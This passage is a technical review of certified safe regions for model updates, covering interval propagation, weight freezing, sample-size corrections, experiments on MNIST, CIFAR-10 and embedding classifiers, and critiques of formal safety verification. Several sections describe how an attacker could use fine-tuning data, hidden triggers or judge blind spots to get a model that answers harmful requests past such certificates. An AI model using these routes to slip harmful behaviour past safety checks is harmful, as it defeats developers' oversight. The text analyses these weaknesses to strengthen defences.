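A developer could run separate searches to compute different boxes, such as one with room for new languages and another with room for new topics. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest biasing each box toward a different kind of later task, but they did not test the idea.

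### Freezing some weights to free others

Allowing one weight a wider range in the box leaves less room for the others, so freezing the right weights can help learning. In the two-parameter classifier, suppose the new task is to accept the input (−8, 9). The best point in the box [1.6, 2.4] × [0.6, 1.4] is (1.6, 1.4), which still rejects the input, with a score of 12.6 − 12.8 = −0.2. Freezing θ₁ at 2 instead lets θ₂ range from 0.2 to 1.8. This region is a line segment with no area, but it contains (2, 1.8), which accepts the input with a score of 0.2.

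Freezing θ₂ at 1 instead would not have worked, because θ₁ could then range from 1.2 to 2.8 and the best score would be −0.6.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use two importance measures from continual learning to choose which weights to freeze. *Fisher information*, in the form used here, scores each weight by the average squared gradient of the log-probability with respect to that weight. *Synaptic intelligence* scores each weight by how much it contributed to reducing the loss over the whole course of training.

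When later tasks are unknown, one approach is to freeze the weights most important to the old task. The bound then has fewer sources of uncertainty, and the remaining weights can move further. In the small classifier, this approach gives no reason to freeze one weight rather than the other, because both have the same average squared effect on the scores of the three old inputs.

The other option uses *lookahead* data, a small sample of what the next task is likely to contain. The program measures each weight's importance to that sample and freezes the least important ones, which leaves room to change the weights that the next task will probably need. For the input (−8, 9), a change in θ₂ has slightly more effect than the same change in θ₁, so this method would correctly freeze θ₁.

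Lookahead data affect only the shape of the box. If the guess about the next task is wrong, the model may learn the real task badly, but the certificate still holds.

The two versions gave very different results in the class-incremental setting on MNIST. The table shows the average accuracy on the second task over 15 runs. Without any freezing, this accuracy was 0.20.

| With lookahead data: share of weights frozen | 50% | 70% | 80% | 82.5% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
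|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synaptic intelligence | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| Fisher information | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.05 |

| Without lookahead data: share of weights frozen | 5% | 10% | 15% | 17.5% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synaptic intelligence | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Fisher information | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.14 |

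The runs varied a lot. At the best setting with lookahead data, the standard deviation was 0.18 for synaptic intelligence and 0.15 for Fisher information, so each average has a standard error of about 0.05. The improvement from 0.20 to 0.73 is far too large to be chance, but the difference between freezing 80% and 82.5% could easily be. The choice of importance measure hardly mattered. Having data about the next task improved results a great deal, and a developer without it should expect results closer to 0.39.

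The share of weights to freeze also needs tuning. Accuracy fell to about 0.39 with 90% frozen, and with 95% frozen the second task was almost impossible to learn. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also describe a softer version that penalizes giving room to important weights instead of freezing them, but they tested only freezing.

A developer can also prepare the starting model. After training on the first pair of digits, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' network confidently classified images of later digits as one of that pair. Changing those predictions might have required moving the weights a long way, perhaps further than the box allowed. The researchers therefore fed the network random noise during training and penalized it slightly whenever its output on the noise differed from equal probabilities for all classes. This makes the model less confident on unfamiliar images before the search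 for a box begins.

### The MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments

In their main tests, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compared their method with EWC, LwF, InterContiNet and plain sequential training in all three settings. They report the main results only in plots, so the comparisons below don't include exact accuracies.

On MNIST, they paired an odd digit with an even one at random for each of 100 runs. The network had two convolutional layers, each with eight channels and 5 × 5 filters, followed by one dense layer. They computed boxes for the whole network and trained all its layers, making five passes through the data for each pair. After training on each pair, they computed a new box and intersected it with the earlier ones.

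All the continual-learning methods did well in the task-incremental setting. In the class-incremental setting, the provably safe method was competitive with the others and also guaranteed a minimum level of performance. In the domain-incremental setting, its average performance was again competitive, and it retained the first task better.

They also repeated the test 15 times with stored examples of earlier tasks, in memories of 1,000, 5,000 and 15,000 images. More memory improved results in the domain-incremental and class-incremental settings, but had no clear effect in the task-incremental setting, which was already easy. The program could recompute the box up to seven times per task in the class-incremental setting and only once in the task-incremental one. The paper lists a memory of 3,750 images for A-GEM, which equals 15,000 if it applies to each of four earlier tasks. The paper does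 not say whether it does, so the comparison with A-GEM needs some care.

For CIFAR-10, they used a ResNet18, a much deeper image network pretrained on other data. They trained the whole network on the first task and then froze almost all of it. According to the main text, later tasks changed only the final linear layer, but the appendix describes a small multilayer classifier on top of the frozen network. Either way, the certified box covers only the unfrozen part. The frozen layers have no weight uncertainty, so they add nothing to the width of the ranges. Freezing them also avoids the problem with batch normalisation, as long as the running averages stay fixed too.

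The paper is inconsistent about the tasks as well. The main text describes five tasks drawn at random from the ten classes, but the appendix lists four pairs chosen by hand, each with an animal and a vehicle, such as cat and truck. CIFAR-10 has only four kinds of vehicle, so a fifth such pair is impossible.

Over 15 runs, the method was competitive with the others. It was consistently more accurate in the domain-incremental setting, although its guaranteed minimum accuracy was below what the other methods achieved, which is normal for a worst-case bound. All methods did badly in the class-incremental setting, where Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues claim a clear advantage only for preserving the first task.

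These results are good evidence that a certified box can leave a small network enough room to learn. The CIFAR-10 results provide much less evidence about certifying a deep network, because almost none of its weights could change.

The method takes more time than training without a guarantee, but less than InterContiNet. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues timed each method on two MNIST tasks, averaging over 50 runs:

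| Method | Total time | Time spent finding the region |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 16.1 s | none |
| EWC | 15.2 s | none |
| A-GEM | 20.3 s | none |
| Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues | 43.2 s | 12.9 s |
| InterContiNet | 70.1 s | 51.8 s |

They report that the method took 27.1 seconds longer than plain training. Computing the box took 12.9 of those seconds, which is less than half, although they write that it took most of the extra time. The other 14.2 seconds probably went mostly into projecting the weights during training. The projection has to be repeated with every later update, whereas a developer who protects only the original task computes the box once.

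## What does a certificate promise about the model's behaviour?

A certificate guarantees that every model in a region has an average score at or below a threshold on a chosen distribution of examples. This may fall short of what the developer wanted, because the calculation uses only a sample from the distribution, an average can hide serious failures, and the score may be a poor measure of safety.

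### From a sample to the distribution

In the earlier example, every model in the box gets at least 950 of 1,000 held-out examples right, so the worst-case error rate on the sample is 5%. The sample may happen to be easier than the distribution P.

Hoeffding's inequality limits the effect of luck. Let the scores lie between 0 and 1, with an average of μ over P and an average of m over N independent examples. For any positive number s, Markov's inequality gives

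Pr(μ − m ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−sNε) · E[ e^(sN(μ − m)) ].

Because the examples are independent, the last factor is a product of N terms, one per example, and Hoeffding proved that each term is at most e^(s²/8). The right-hand side is therefore at most e^(Ns²/8 − sNε). This is smallest at s = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2Nε²). Setting it equal to β, the risk of error that the developer accepts, gives the correction

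ε = √( ln(1/β) / 2N ).

At 99% confidence, β is 0.01, and the correction for 1,000 examples is 0.048. Every model in the box above therefore has an error rate of at most 9.8% on P. To certify a threshold δ, the average on the sample must be at most δ − ε.

Hoeffding's formula requires far more examples than necessary when failures are very rare. To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, it needs about 230 million examples without a failure. A direct calculation needs far fewer. If the true failure rate is p, all N examples pass with probability (1 − p)^N, which falls to 1% at about 46,000 examples when p = 0.0001.

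| Examples | Correction, one region | Correction, 35 regions | Highest failure rate if every example passes (one region) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.107 | 0.143 | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.048 | 0.064 | 0.46% |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 0.020 | 0.046% |
| 46,000 | 0.007 | 0.009 | 0.01% |

All the numbers in the table are for 99% confidence. The remaining 1% is the risk that the sample is misleading. This risk doesn't grow with the number of updates, since the developer draws the sample only once. But if the sample is misleading, the region may contain unsafe models, and any later update could end at one of them.

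Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues give Hoeffding's correction and a looser one based on Chebyshev's inequality, which can be as large as 0.158 for 1,000 examples. Both require a limit on how much the score can vary, and cross-entropy has no upper limit. The researchers suggest clipping such scores at a maximum value. The certificate then covers only the clipped score, and the average of the original score could be much higher.

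### Why one sample can cover infinitely many models

Hoeffding's inequality concerns a single average, but the region contains infinitely many models, each with its own. One application is still enough, because interval propagation produces a single worst-case score for each example. Call this score b(x, y). No model in the region scores higher than b(x, y) on that example, so for every θ′ in the region,

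E_P[ φ(θ′, x, y) ] ≤ E_P[ b(x, y) ] ≤ B + ε,

where B is the average of b over the sample. The first inequality is always true. The second holds with 99% confidence, and θ′ does not appear in it. The certificate therefore covers every model in the region at once, including one that an attacker picks after reading the whole sample.

This argument requires the developer to fix the region before drawing the certifying sample. If the search for the region used the same examples, b depends on the sample, and Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies.

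The error can be large. Suppose the inputs of a linear image classifier include 500 rare marks. Each mark appears in one image in 1,000, always with the same class, and no image has two marks. A sample of 1,000 images misses a given mark with probability 0.999^1000, or 37%, so it misses about 184 of them. The weight on a missing mark is multiplied by zero in every sampled image, so the search can widen that weight's range without raising the bound. The box can then contain a model that misclassifies every image with one of the 184 marks, and these images make up 18.4% of P. If the same sample shows no failures, Hoeffding's formula would wrongly give an error rate of at most 4.8%.

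A fresh sample of 1,000 images would contain about 184 of the misclassified ones, so the certificate would correctly fail. The simplest fix is therefore to split the data into three parts, one to train the model, one to search for the region and one to certify it.

A developer who uses one fresh sample to certify several regions needs a larger correction. With K regions, allowing each certificate a risk of β/K keeps the risk of any error at or below β, so ln(1/β) becomes ln(K/β). Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues ran 700 search steps in their language-model experiments and saved a box every 20 steps, producing 35 boxes. For 1,000 examples, certifying all 35 raises the correction only from 0.048 to 0.064, and the developer may then use any of them, for any reason. The developer can instead treat all the boxes as one region and take each example's worst score across them, which needs no extra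 correction but gives a higher average.

Reusing the search data is impractical because the same formula would have to allow for every box that the search might have returned. If a network has 1,000 weights and the program stores each of the 2,000 limits in eight bits, there are 2^16,000 possible boxes. Reducing the correction to 0.05 would then take about 2.2 million examples, compared with fewer than 1,000 for a fresh sample.

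Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues require independent held-out examples and warn that a region computed without a correction for sample size may be unsound. But they state their correction for one updated model, not for a region, and they give no correction for choosing among several saved boxes, though they describe ways to choose. Their pseudocode uses the first task's data both to train the model and to compute the region, with no fresh certifying sample and no correction. The paper gives no confidence level for its experimental certificates. It is safest to read them as bounds on the examples used, which may not extend to new ones.

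The version with stored data draws 200 old examples per task each time it recomputes a region. Even a fresh sample of that size would need a correction of 0.107. These samples may not be fresh, because they come from a store that the program may already have used to shape earlier regions, and therefore the current model.

### What an average can hide

If harmful requests make up 1% of P, a threshold of 0.01 allows the model to comply with all of them. An attacker who controls the fine-tuning data can aim for this by pairing harmful requests with helpful answers and ordinary requests with ordinary answers. Projection keeps the model inside the region, but the region may contain a model that complies with every harmful request and makes no other mistakes, and the certificate would still be correct for that model.

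The obvious remedy is to certify on harmful requests alone, which also takes fewer examples. To show from ordinary traffic that the model fails on fewer than 1% of harmful requests, the developer must show that its overall failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. That takes those 46,000 examples without a failure, and only about 460 of them would be harmful. Sampling harmful requests directly gives the same assurance with 459 requests and no failures. The developer also needs a separate certificate for harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would pass the one for harmful requests.

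Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certify hate-speech classifiers using macro-accuracy, which gives equal weight to accuracy on hateful texts and accuracy on other texts. A macro error of at most 1% allows errors on at most 2% of hateful texts, however rare those texts are. The correction for finite sample size must be calculated for each class, and most of it comes from the smaller class. With 1,000 hateful and 9,000 other texts, the correction is 0.034, compared with 0.015 for ordinary accuracy on the same 10,000 texts.

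A certificate for harmful requests bounds only the average failure rate, and failures can concentrate in one kind of request. Qi and colleagues' test had 30 instructions for each of 11 prohibited uses. Even if a model passed on 30 random requests of one kind, its failure rate for that kind could be as high as 14%, at 99% confidence. Showing with 99% confidence that all 11 rates are below 1% would take 697 requests of each kind, or 7,667 in total, with no failures.

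Dividing requests into categories doesn't help against a hidden trigger, such as the secret phrase in Goel and colleagues' experiment. A random sample from P would almost never contain that phrase, so a mechanism can return a model with such a trigger and still be δ-safe, even when the developer knows P perfectly.

A stronger kind of certificate covers every input in a stated set. The program starts interval propagation with a range for each input as well as each weight. Take the two-parameter classifier and the box [1.6, 2.4] × [0.6, 1.4]. The input (1, −1) has a lowest score of 0.2 in this box. If each coordinate of the input may also move by r, the lowest score is

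1.6(1 − r) − 1.4(1 + r) = 0.2 − 3r.

Every classifier in the box therefore accepts every input with r below 0.067. This part of the guarantee doesn't rely on sampling, so the 1% risk doesn't apply to it. However, it uses up some of the safety margin, and a developer who wants to cover more inputs usually has to settle for a smaller box of weights.

The two kinds of guarantee can be combined. For each sampled example, b can be the worst score over both the models in the region and the inputs near that example. Hoeffding's correction applies as before because b is still one number per example.

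With text, it's harder to say which inputs count as near. If each of ten words in a request has three substitutes, there are about a million versions. A program can enclose them in ranges by taking the lowest and highest values of each word and its substitutes in each coordinate of the model's input. Those ranges also include many points that match no word, which loosens the bound, and they leave out a translation of the request or the same request in code. The set that matters is all harmful requests, which nobody knows how to describe as a range of numbers.

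### Writing refusal as a score

Suppose the developer wants a chatbot to keep refusing harmful requests. To certify this, they need a score φ that a program can compute for one model and bound for all the models in a region. Candidate scores that are easier to bound tend to be further from what the developer means by refusal.

The easiest behaviour to certify is a classifier's label. The classifier marks each request as harmful or harmless, and ordinary code sends a fixed refusal whenever the mark is "harmful". The score is 1 for a harmful request that the classifier marks as harmless. Interval propagation bounds this score from the logits, exactly as it does for images. If updates change only the classifier, the certificate limits the share of harmful requests that get past the classifier, but not how the chatbot answers them.

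Another candidate uses the chatbot's own probabilities. Let φ be 1 minus the probability that the answer begins with chosen words, such as "I can't help". That probability is a product with one factor per token:

p(t₁ | x) · p(t₂ | x, t₁) · p(t₃ | x, t₁, t₂).

The words are fixed, so each factor comes from running the network on a known text, and interval propagation can give it a lower bound. If the three lower bounds are 0.99, 0.98 and 0.99, multiplying them shows that every model in the region starts with these words with a probability of at least 0.96.

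A model can open with "I can't help" and then give the instructions anyway. An attacker who knows how the score works can write training data that teaches the model to do this. The score also counts a refusal worded differently as a failure, but that only makes the certificate stricter than necessary.

Bounding the probability of the whole refusal, including the token that ends the answer, removes the loophole because nothing can follow it, but the bound is weaker. If a refusal has 20 tokens and each has a lower bound of 0.99, the lower bound for the whole refusal is only 0.82. The developer can add up the bounds for several complete refusals, since the model gives only one answer at a time. If the chatbot always picks its most likely token, the developer can use a simpler check. If the refusal's next token has the highest logit at every step, even in the worst case, every model in the region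 gives that refusal.

A judge's score of full answers comes closest to what the developer wants. Let J(x, a) run from 0 for a safe answer to 1 for a harmful one. The score for a request is then

φ(θ, x) = Σ p(a | x; θ) · J(x, a),

summed over all possible answers a. A developer can estimate this for one model by sampling answers and judging them. Bounding it for a region is much harder. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 answers of 100 tokens, and different models in the region may give different ones. A program can get a valid bound by listing some complete answers that the judge rates 0, adding up the lower bounds on their probabilities and subtracting the total from 1. With only the 20-token refusal on the list, the bound on φ is 0.18. In practice, then, the bound for the judge's score falls back on the bound for complete refusals.

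Even an exact bound would apply to the judge's assessment of harm, not to the harm itself. If the judge fails to detect some kinds of harmful answers, the region may contain models that give such answers, and an attacker can train towards those models.

### New inputs and new abilities

The distribution P describes the requests that the developer expected when computing the region. Suppose P contains only English requests, and a later update involves training the model to handle Welsh. The certificate still holds for the English requests, but it doesn't cover harmful requests in Welsh, which the old model couldn't handle.

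Adding Welsh requests to P in advance may help, depending on the score. The old model answers them with nonsense, which a judge of harmful content would rate as safe, so a safe region around the old model could exist. If the score instead checks whether answers open with a refusal, the old model already fails, and no invariant region exists for the Welsh requests.

New abilities can also change which answers are harmful. A model that writes only broken code can safely attempt a request for a network-scanning tool. After it learns to program, it may need to refuse the same request, but a score fixed before the update would still count an attempt as harmless. The developer would have to revise φ, make the current model safe under the revised φ and compute a new region.

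*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes a related point about testing. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without an intervention, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. (If the rate were exactly that, the car would still have a 37% chance of a clean run, so the confidence is only 63%.) The inference fails if other drivers get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them. The paper recommends assuming that the distribution of situations will change, because powerful AI will itself create new ones.

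### Can safety be specified formally?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes that developers prove the safety of advanced AI systems using three components. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification or bounds the chance that it doesn't. Without a world model, a verifier can check only how outputs relate to inputs. The certificates for model updates are of this kind, so they avoid the difficulty of modelling the world but don't cover what happens after someone reads an answer.

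Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, which means no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every context. Level 2 includes rules written in ordinary language and interpreted by an opaque AI system, so a language model acting as judge belongs roughly there. Level 3 includes hand-written formal rules for limited properties, such as the refusal-opening score.

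A chatbot is a hard case because whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world. Requiring that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful would need a reliable way to read beliefs from a network. The word "harm" also has disputed borderline cases. An easier measure may track harm well in normal use but stop tracking it once a system optimises for the measure, an effect known as Goodhart's law. This matters a great deal for a δ-safe mechanism, which has to withstand an attacker searching the region for the model where the measure and the harm differ most.

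In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers formally verified some of the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. This covered bugs in that software but did not guarantee a successful landing, and by one analysis software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions. Dickson also doubts that anyone can define misinformation, since a genuine photograph can mislead out of context.

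Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that a world model and a specification only move the problem, because someone still has to show that they match reality. He would rather spend the effort on identifying threats directly. He also warns against treating a computer's rounded numbers as exact. The known solution for interval propagation is to round every lower limit down and every upper limit up, and to allow for rounding in the deployed model. The formulas in Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues are for exact arithmetic, so a strict implementation would have to add these steps.

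A later defence, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, argues that a specification need not capture all human preferences. It can list the states that a particular system must avoid, or require only that a simpler backup controller could always bring the system back to safety. People can also inspect and correct an explicit specification. These replies work best for systems such as electrical grids, where engineers can measure the relevant states. For chatbots, the case that matters most for refusals, the paper largely agrees with the critics and concedes that "formally specifying safety seems intractable".

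Recent programmes have moved towards properties that are easier to state. Safeguarded AI, a programme funded by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind verified "gatekeepers". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, proposed a formally verified firewall as a demonstration. The programme's revised thesis, Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), focuses on software, hardware and physical infrastructure. Ammann argues that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, so people must audit those most carefully. The thesis also treats the choice of acceptable risks as partly political and holds that the people affected should have a say in it.

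Partial specifications can still be valuable. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends proving that an AI agent can operate only within approved systems, which would restrict its actions without requiring a definition of harm. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave, but it supports further work. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that any sound verification system has a permanent limit on what it can prove, even with unlimited computing power. This limit is not a serious obstacle for updates, because the update mechanism needs only one useful region that it can prove safe.

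An update mechanism can also avoid defining harm by using the old model as the standard. The score is 1 if the new model's answer to a request differs from an answer that people have already approved, and 0 otherwise. This score is much easier to specify than safety, and if the approved answers are fixed, the same token-by-token bounds apply as for a complete refusal. It suits a list of critical requests where the developer wants no change. For most requests it is too strict, because it would count a better answer as a failure.

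## How far does the method reach with large language models?

In work on language models so far, the certified regions cover only a small classifier that reads the model's output, and the language model itself stays frozen. Experiments that update the language model have used estimated regions instead of proved ones.

### Classifiers on frozen embeddings

An embedding model turns a text into a fixed-length list of numbers that reflects its meaning. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues took five such models, from OpenAI, Mistral, Together, Alibaba and Voyage, and trained a linear layer on top of each to label comments as hateful or not. The training data came from Jigsaw, a collection of online comments. They then computed boxes that guarantee the linear layer a minimum macro-accuracy on Jigsaw, and updated the layer inside those boxes on five other hate-speech datasets, including one of tweets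 and one of hateful messages that use emoji.

The embedding models never changed, which makes the proof much easier. Let h be the embedding of a text. Each class has its own list of weights w, and its score is w·h. Suppose weight i can move by a_i for the right class and by b_i for the wrong class. The gap g between the two scores can then fall to

g − Σ (a_i + b_i)|h_i|.

One model in the box reaches this value, because every weight can move as far as possible in the harmful direction at once. Interval propagation gives the exact worst case for each text because the embedding has no uncertainty, each weight acts only once, and no later layer widens the range. The only remaining pessimism comes from averaging over texts.

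For example, if an embedding has 1,000 numbers of size 0.03 and the gap is 1.2, every weight can change by almost 0.02 without causing the classifier to make a mistake on that text. If five hidden layers followed, and each multiplied the radius by 30 as in the earlier example, interval propagation would guarantee this only for changes of less than a billionth per weight.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues report non-trivial guarantees on Jigsaw for every combination of embedding model and dataset, often high enough to keep much of the original accuracy. Training inside the boxes sometimes slightly reduced accuracy on the new dataset. The paper shows these results only in plots, so exact figures are not available.

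It is hard to tell how much learning the boxes prevented. The plots compare all five embedding models with one baseline, which uses Together's M2-BERT and no box. A classifier that uses an OpenAI embedding inside a box may beat that baseline because the embedding is better, even if the box limited what the classifier learned. A fairer test would compare each embedding model with and without the box. The new tasks were also close to the old one, because all six datasets are for detecting hateful text, so a classifier that already does well on Jigsaw may need only a small update.

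In the second experiment, the classifier first learned to label English texts as negative, neutral or positive, and then trained on other languages from XLM-T, a set of tweets in eight languages. The baseline was EWC with Voyage's embeddings. With embeddings from Google's Gemini, Voyage and OpenAI, the certified method did about as well as this baseline and occasionally better. Only the Voyage comparison used the same embeddings for both methods.

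Lookahead data helped here too. With OpenAI's embeddings, freezing the 85% of weights that mattered least to a sample of the next task gave results at least as good as no freezing in every setting tested. Using synaptic intelligence to choose the weights noticeably improved both the guarantees and the accuracy on the new task.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call the sentiment results the first empirical evidence that formal guarantees against forgetting or loss of alignment can work in real language-model pipelines. That is fair for a pipeline whose language model stays fixed, but the guarantee depends on the embeddings staying the same. Some of the language models are commercial services, and if the provider replaces the model, every h changes and the certificate no longer applies.

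### From a classifier to a chat model

The certified classifier could serve as a filter in front of a chatbot, but the certificate would not cover the chatbot's own refusals, which depend on weights in every layer.

The same mathematics could cover one small part of a chat model, the output matrix, which multiplies a feature vector to give a score for every token in the vocabulary. Suppose a developer freezes everything else and stores a harmful request with the full refusal. The feature vector at each position of that text is then fixed, so interval propagation can find the exact worst-case gap between the score of the refusal's next token and the score of every other token. If all these gaps are positive, every model in the box gives that refusal when it picks the most likely token at each step.

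Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues did not test this, and it would probably have limited use. In Llama-3.1-8B, the output matrix contains about 525 million of the eight billion weights. Changing it alters how the model turns its features into words, but can't create new features. Ordinary fine-tuning, including LoRA, usually changes the attention or feed-forward weights throughout the model. Some smaller models also use the same matrix to encode their input, so changing it would also alter the feature vectors.

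### What goes wrong inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Each token is represented by a list of numbers, and each part adds its result to those numbers.

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, or 64 parts. If each part only doubled the width of the ranges, the range caused by a change in the first part would be about 9 × 10¹⁸ times as wide by the end. The real factors could be larger than two, because the reasoning that gave a factor of 30 for a layer with 1,000 inputs gives about 64 for the 4,096 numbers that Llama keeps for each token.

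As a result, early layers can end up frozen. Many models store weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, in which neighbouring numbers near 0.02 are about 0.0001 apart. If the permitted range for a weight is narrower than that, the current value may be the only one in the range that the computer can store.

LoRA reduces the number of uncertain weights, but if every layer has an adapter, uncertainty still enters at the first layer and passes through all the others. A developer can avoid this by training adapters only in the last few layers, but that limits what the model can learn.

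Interval propagation also gives loose bounds for attention. For each token, the model computes a score for every earlier token, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The model then uses these weights to average numbers from those tokens. Suppose two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, and each score may vary by 1. The first weight then lies between 0.50 and 0.98, and the second between 0.02 and 0.50. If both tokens carry the number 10, the average is always 10, but interval propagation gives a range of 5.2 to 14.8 because it allows both weights to be low or high together.

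A program can fix this example by using the fact that an average lies between its smallest and largest inputs. The general case is harder because the scores are products of two vectors that both depend on uncertain weights, and the numbers being averaged are uncertain too. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) and *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) are part of a growing literature on verifying transformers, much of which considers changes to the input text while the weights stay fixed.

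A transformer also applies the same weights to every token. In a text of 50 tokens, interval propagation treats each weight as if it could take 50 different values at once. Wurm's proof of hardness also relies on reused weights, although the proof concerns ReLU networks.

Normalisation layers stop the ranges from growing forever by rescaling each token's numbers to a standard overall size, but the proof still fails. With 4,096 numbers, a normalised value can be anywhere from about −64 to 64 before the final scaling, and a range that wide gives almost no information. Dividing by an uncertain size also causes the dependence problem. If x lies between 0.5 and 1.5, x divided by its own size is always 1, but dividing the ranges gives 0.33 to 3.

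The activation functions are a smaller obstacle. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues assume functions that never decrease, but GPT-2 uses GELU, and Llama and Qwen use SiLU, both of which dip below zero before rising. For inputs from −3 to −0.5, SiLU is −0.14 and −0.19 at the two ends but falls to −0.28 in between, so the range has to include that minimum. Llama and Qwen then multiply the SiLU output by another uncertain activation, which widens the range further.

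Generation adds a branching problem, because the program has to consider both continuations wherever a token other than the refusal's next one could score highest. With two possible tokens at each of 20 positions, it has to check about a million texts.

### Rounding, faults and other small weight changes

Developers often quantise a trained model, storing its weights in fewer bits to save memory. Proving that a safety property survives quantisation is easier than proving that it survives fine-tuning, because the box of possible weights is known in advance. If the rounding step is 0.001, no weight moves by more than 0.0005, so a proof for that box covers the rounded model.

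Memory faults are less predictable, since one flipped bit can change a weight greatly. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) proves sound bounds for ReLU networks whose stored weights may change in this way. These networks lack attention and the other transformer operations described above.

Work on language models has mostly sought guarantees other than worst-case proofs. *When Does Compensating Inherited Quantization Error Help?* (2026) proves results about the mean squared error that layer-by-layer rounding causes, and the proof checker Lean has verified many of them. A low mean still allows a large error on a particular input. *SimCert* (2026) offers certificates that a compressed network behaves like the original, but these are probabilistic, so they don't cover the worst case either.

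*Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (2026) comes closer to the idea of a safe set. It groups all implementations of a model that produce the same bounded loss on a declared set of inputs. A developer can change the precision, remove weights or tolerate memory faults without losing the guarantee, provided the result stays in the certified group. Fine-tuning is meant to change behaviour, so it needs more freedom than a requirement of equal loss on the declared inputs would allow.

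*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) uses interval bound propagation over ranges of weights, but builds the region differently, to contain every model that training could have produced if someone had changed up to k training examples. This limits which datasets are allowed, whereas a δ-safe mechanism must accept any dataset.

Quantisation can also void a certified box's guarantee, because rounding a model's weights after projecting them onto the box may move them outside it. To keep the guarantee, the developer must round to values inside the box. No one appears to have published a proof that a useful region covering all the weights of a full-size chat model is safe.

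### Proved and measured radii

The closest attempts are two preprints by Arsenios Scrivens. Both use the Lipschitz ball described earlier, whose radius is the safety margin m divided by a limit L on how fast the behaviour can change.

In *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, Scrivens (2026) first built balls around small neural networks that steer a simulated robot past three round obstacles. For each network, he calculated one radius from a proved constant and another from the sensitivity he measured by changing the weights at random.

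| Parameters | Proved radius | Measured radius | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 0.0090 | 0.0629 | 7 |
| 240 | 0.0021 | 0.0262 | 13 |
| 2,688 | 0.00017 | 0.0346 | 203 |
| 17,408 | 0.00003 | 0.0238 | 769 |

As the networks grow, the measured radius stays within the same order of magnitude, while the proved radius shrinks by a factor of about 300. At 17,408 parameters, a random update within the proved radius can change each weight by only about 0.0000002.

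At these sizes, the guarantee that Scrivens describes as unconditional holds only inside the proved radius. The results table also lists a size of random change at which the ball should accept a useful share of updates, which is 0.00018 per weight for the largest network. An update of that size has a length of about 0.0238, which is the measured radius rather than the proved one, so the proof does not cover the updates that make the method look practical.

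All the random updates Scrivens tested inside the balls were safe, but this is weak evidence about the worst case, because a random direction is almost perpendicular to any particular harmful one. Training, by contrast, follows gradients, and an attacker can deliberately search for the worst direction. He lists the lack of an adversarial test among the limitations.

### GPT-2 and the missing distance

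In the companion preprint, Scrivens applied the method to GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. He added LoRA adapters with 147,456 trainable parameters to its attention layers and trained them for 30 steps on Wikipedia text. A model counted as safe if its perplexity was below 32.6. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that the model is choosing between. The trained model had a perplexity of 16.3.

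Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model could start answering every harmful request without its perplexity on Wikipedia changing much, so this experiment doesn't test refusals.

Scrivens estimated L by changing the adapters in 100 random directions, at distances of up to half the length of the adapter weights. With a safety factor of five, the estimate was 0.168. This can easily be too low. With 147,456 parameters, a random direction typically has a component of about 1/384 along the steepest direction. If the perplexity changes linearly, with a steepest slope of G, the largest slope in 100 random directions would be about G/140. The safety factor would raise the estimate to G/28, which is still 28 times too small.

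With a margin of 16.31, m/L is about 97, but the preprint reports a radius of 2.53 because Scrivens capped it at half the length of the adapter weights. All 50 random models he tested inside this smaller ball were safe. Of 100 he tested outside it, eight were unsafe, all of them more than 1.5 radii (about 3.8) from the centre.

The preprint doesn't state how much further out the eight models were. If L = 0.168 held everywhere, every model within 97 of the centre would be safe, so a single unsafe model closer than that would refute the estimate. An unsafe model at a distance of 3.8, for instance, would mean that the perplexity had risen on average at least 25 times as fast as the estimate allows. The eight models would have to lie more than 38 radii from the centre to be consistent with the estimate, which seems unlikely in a test meant to check the ball's boundary.

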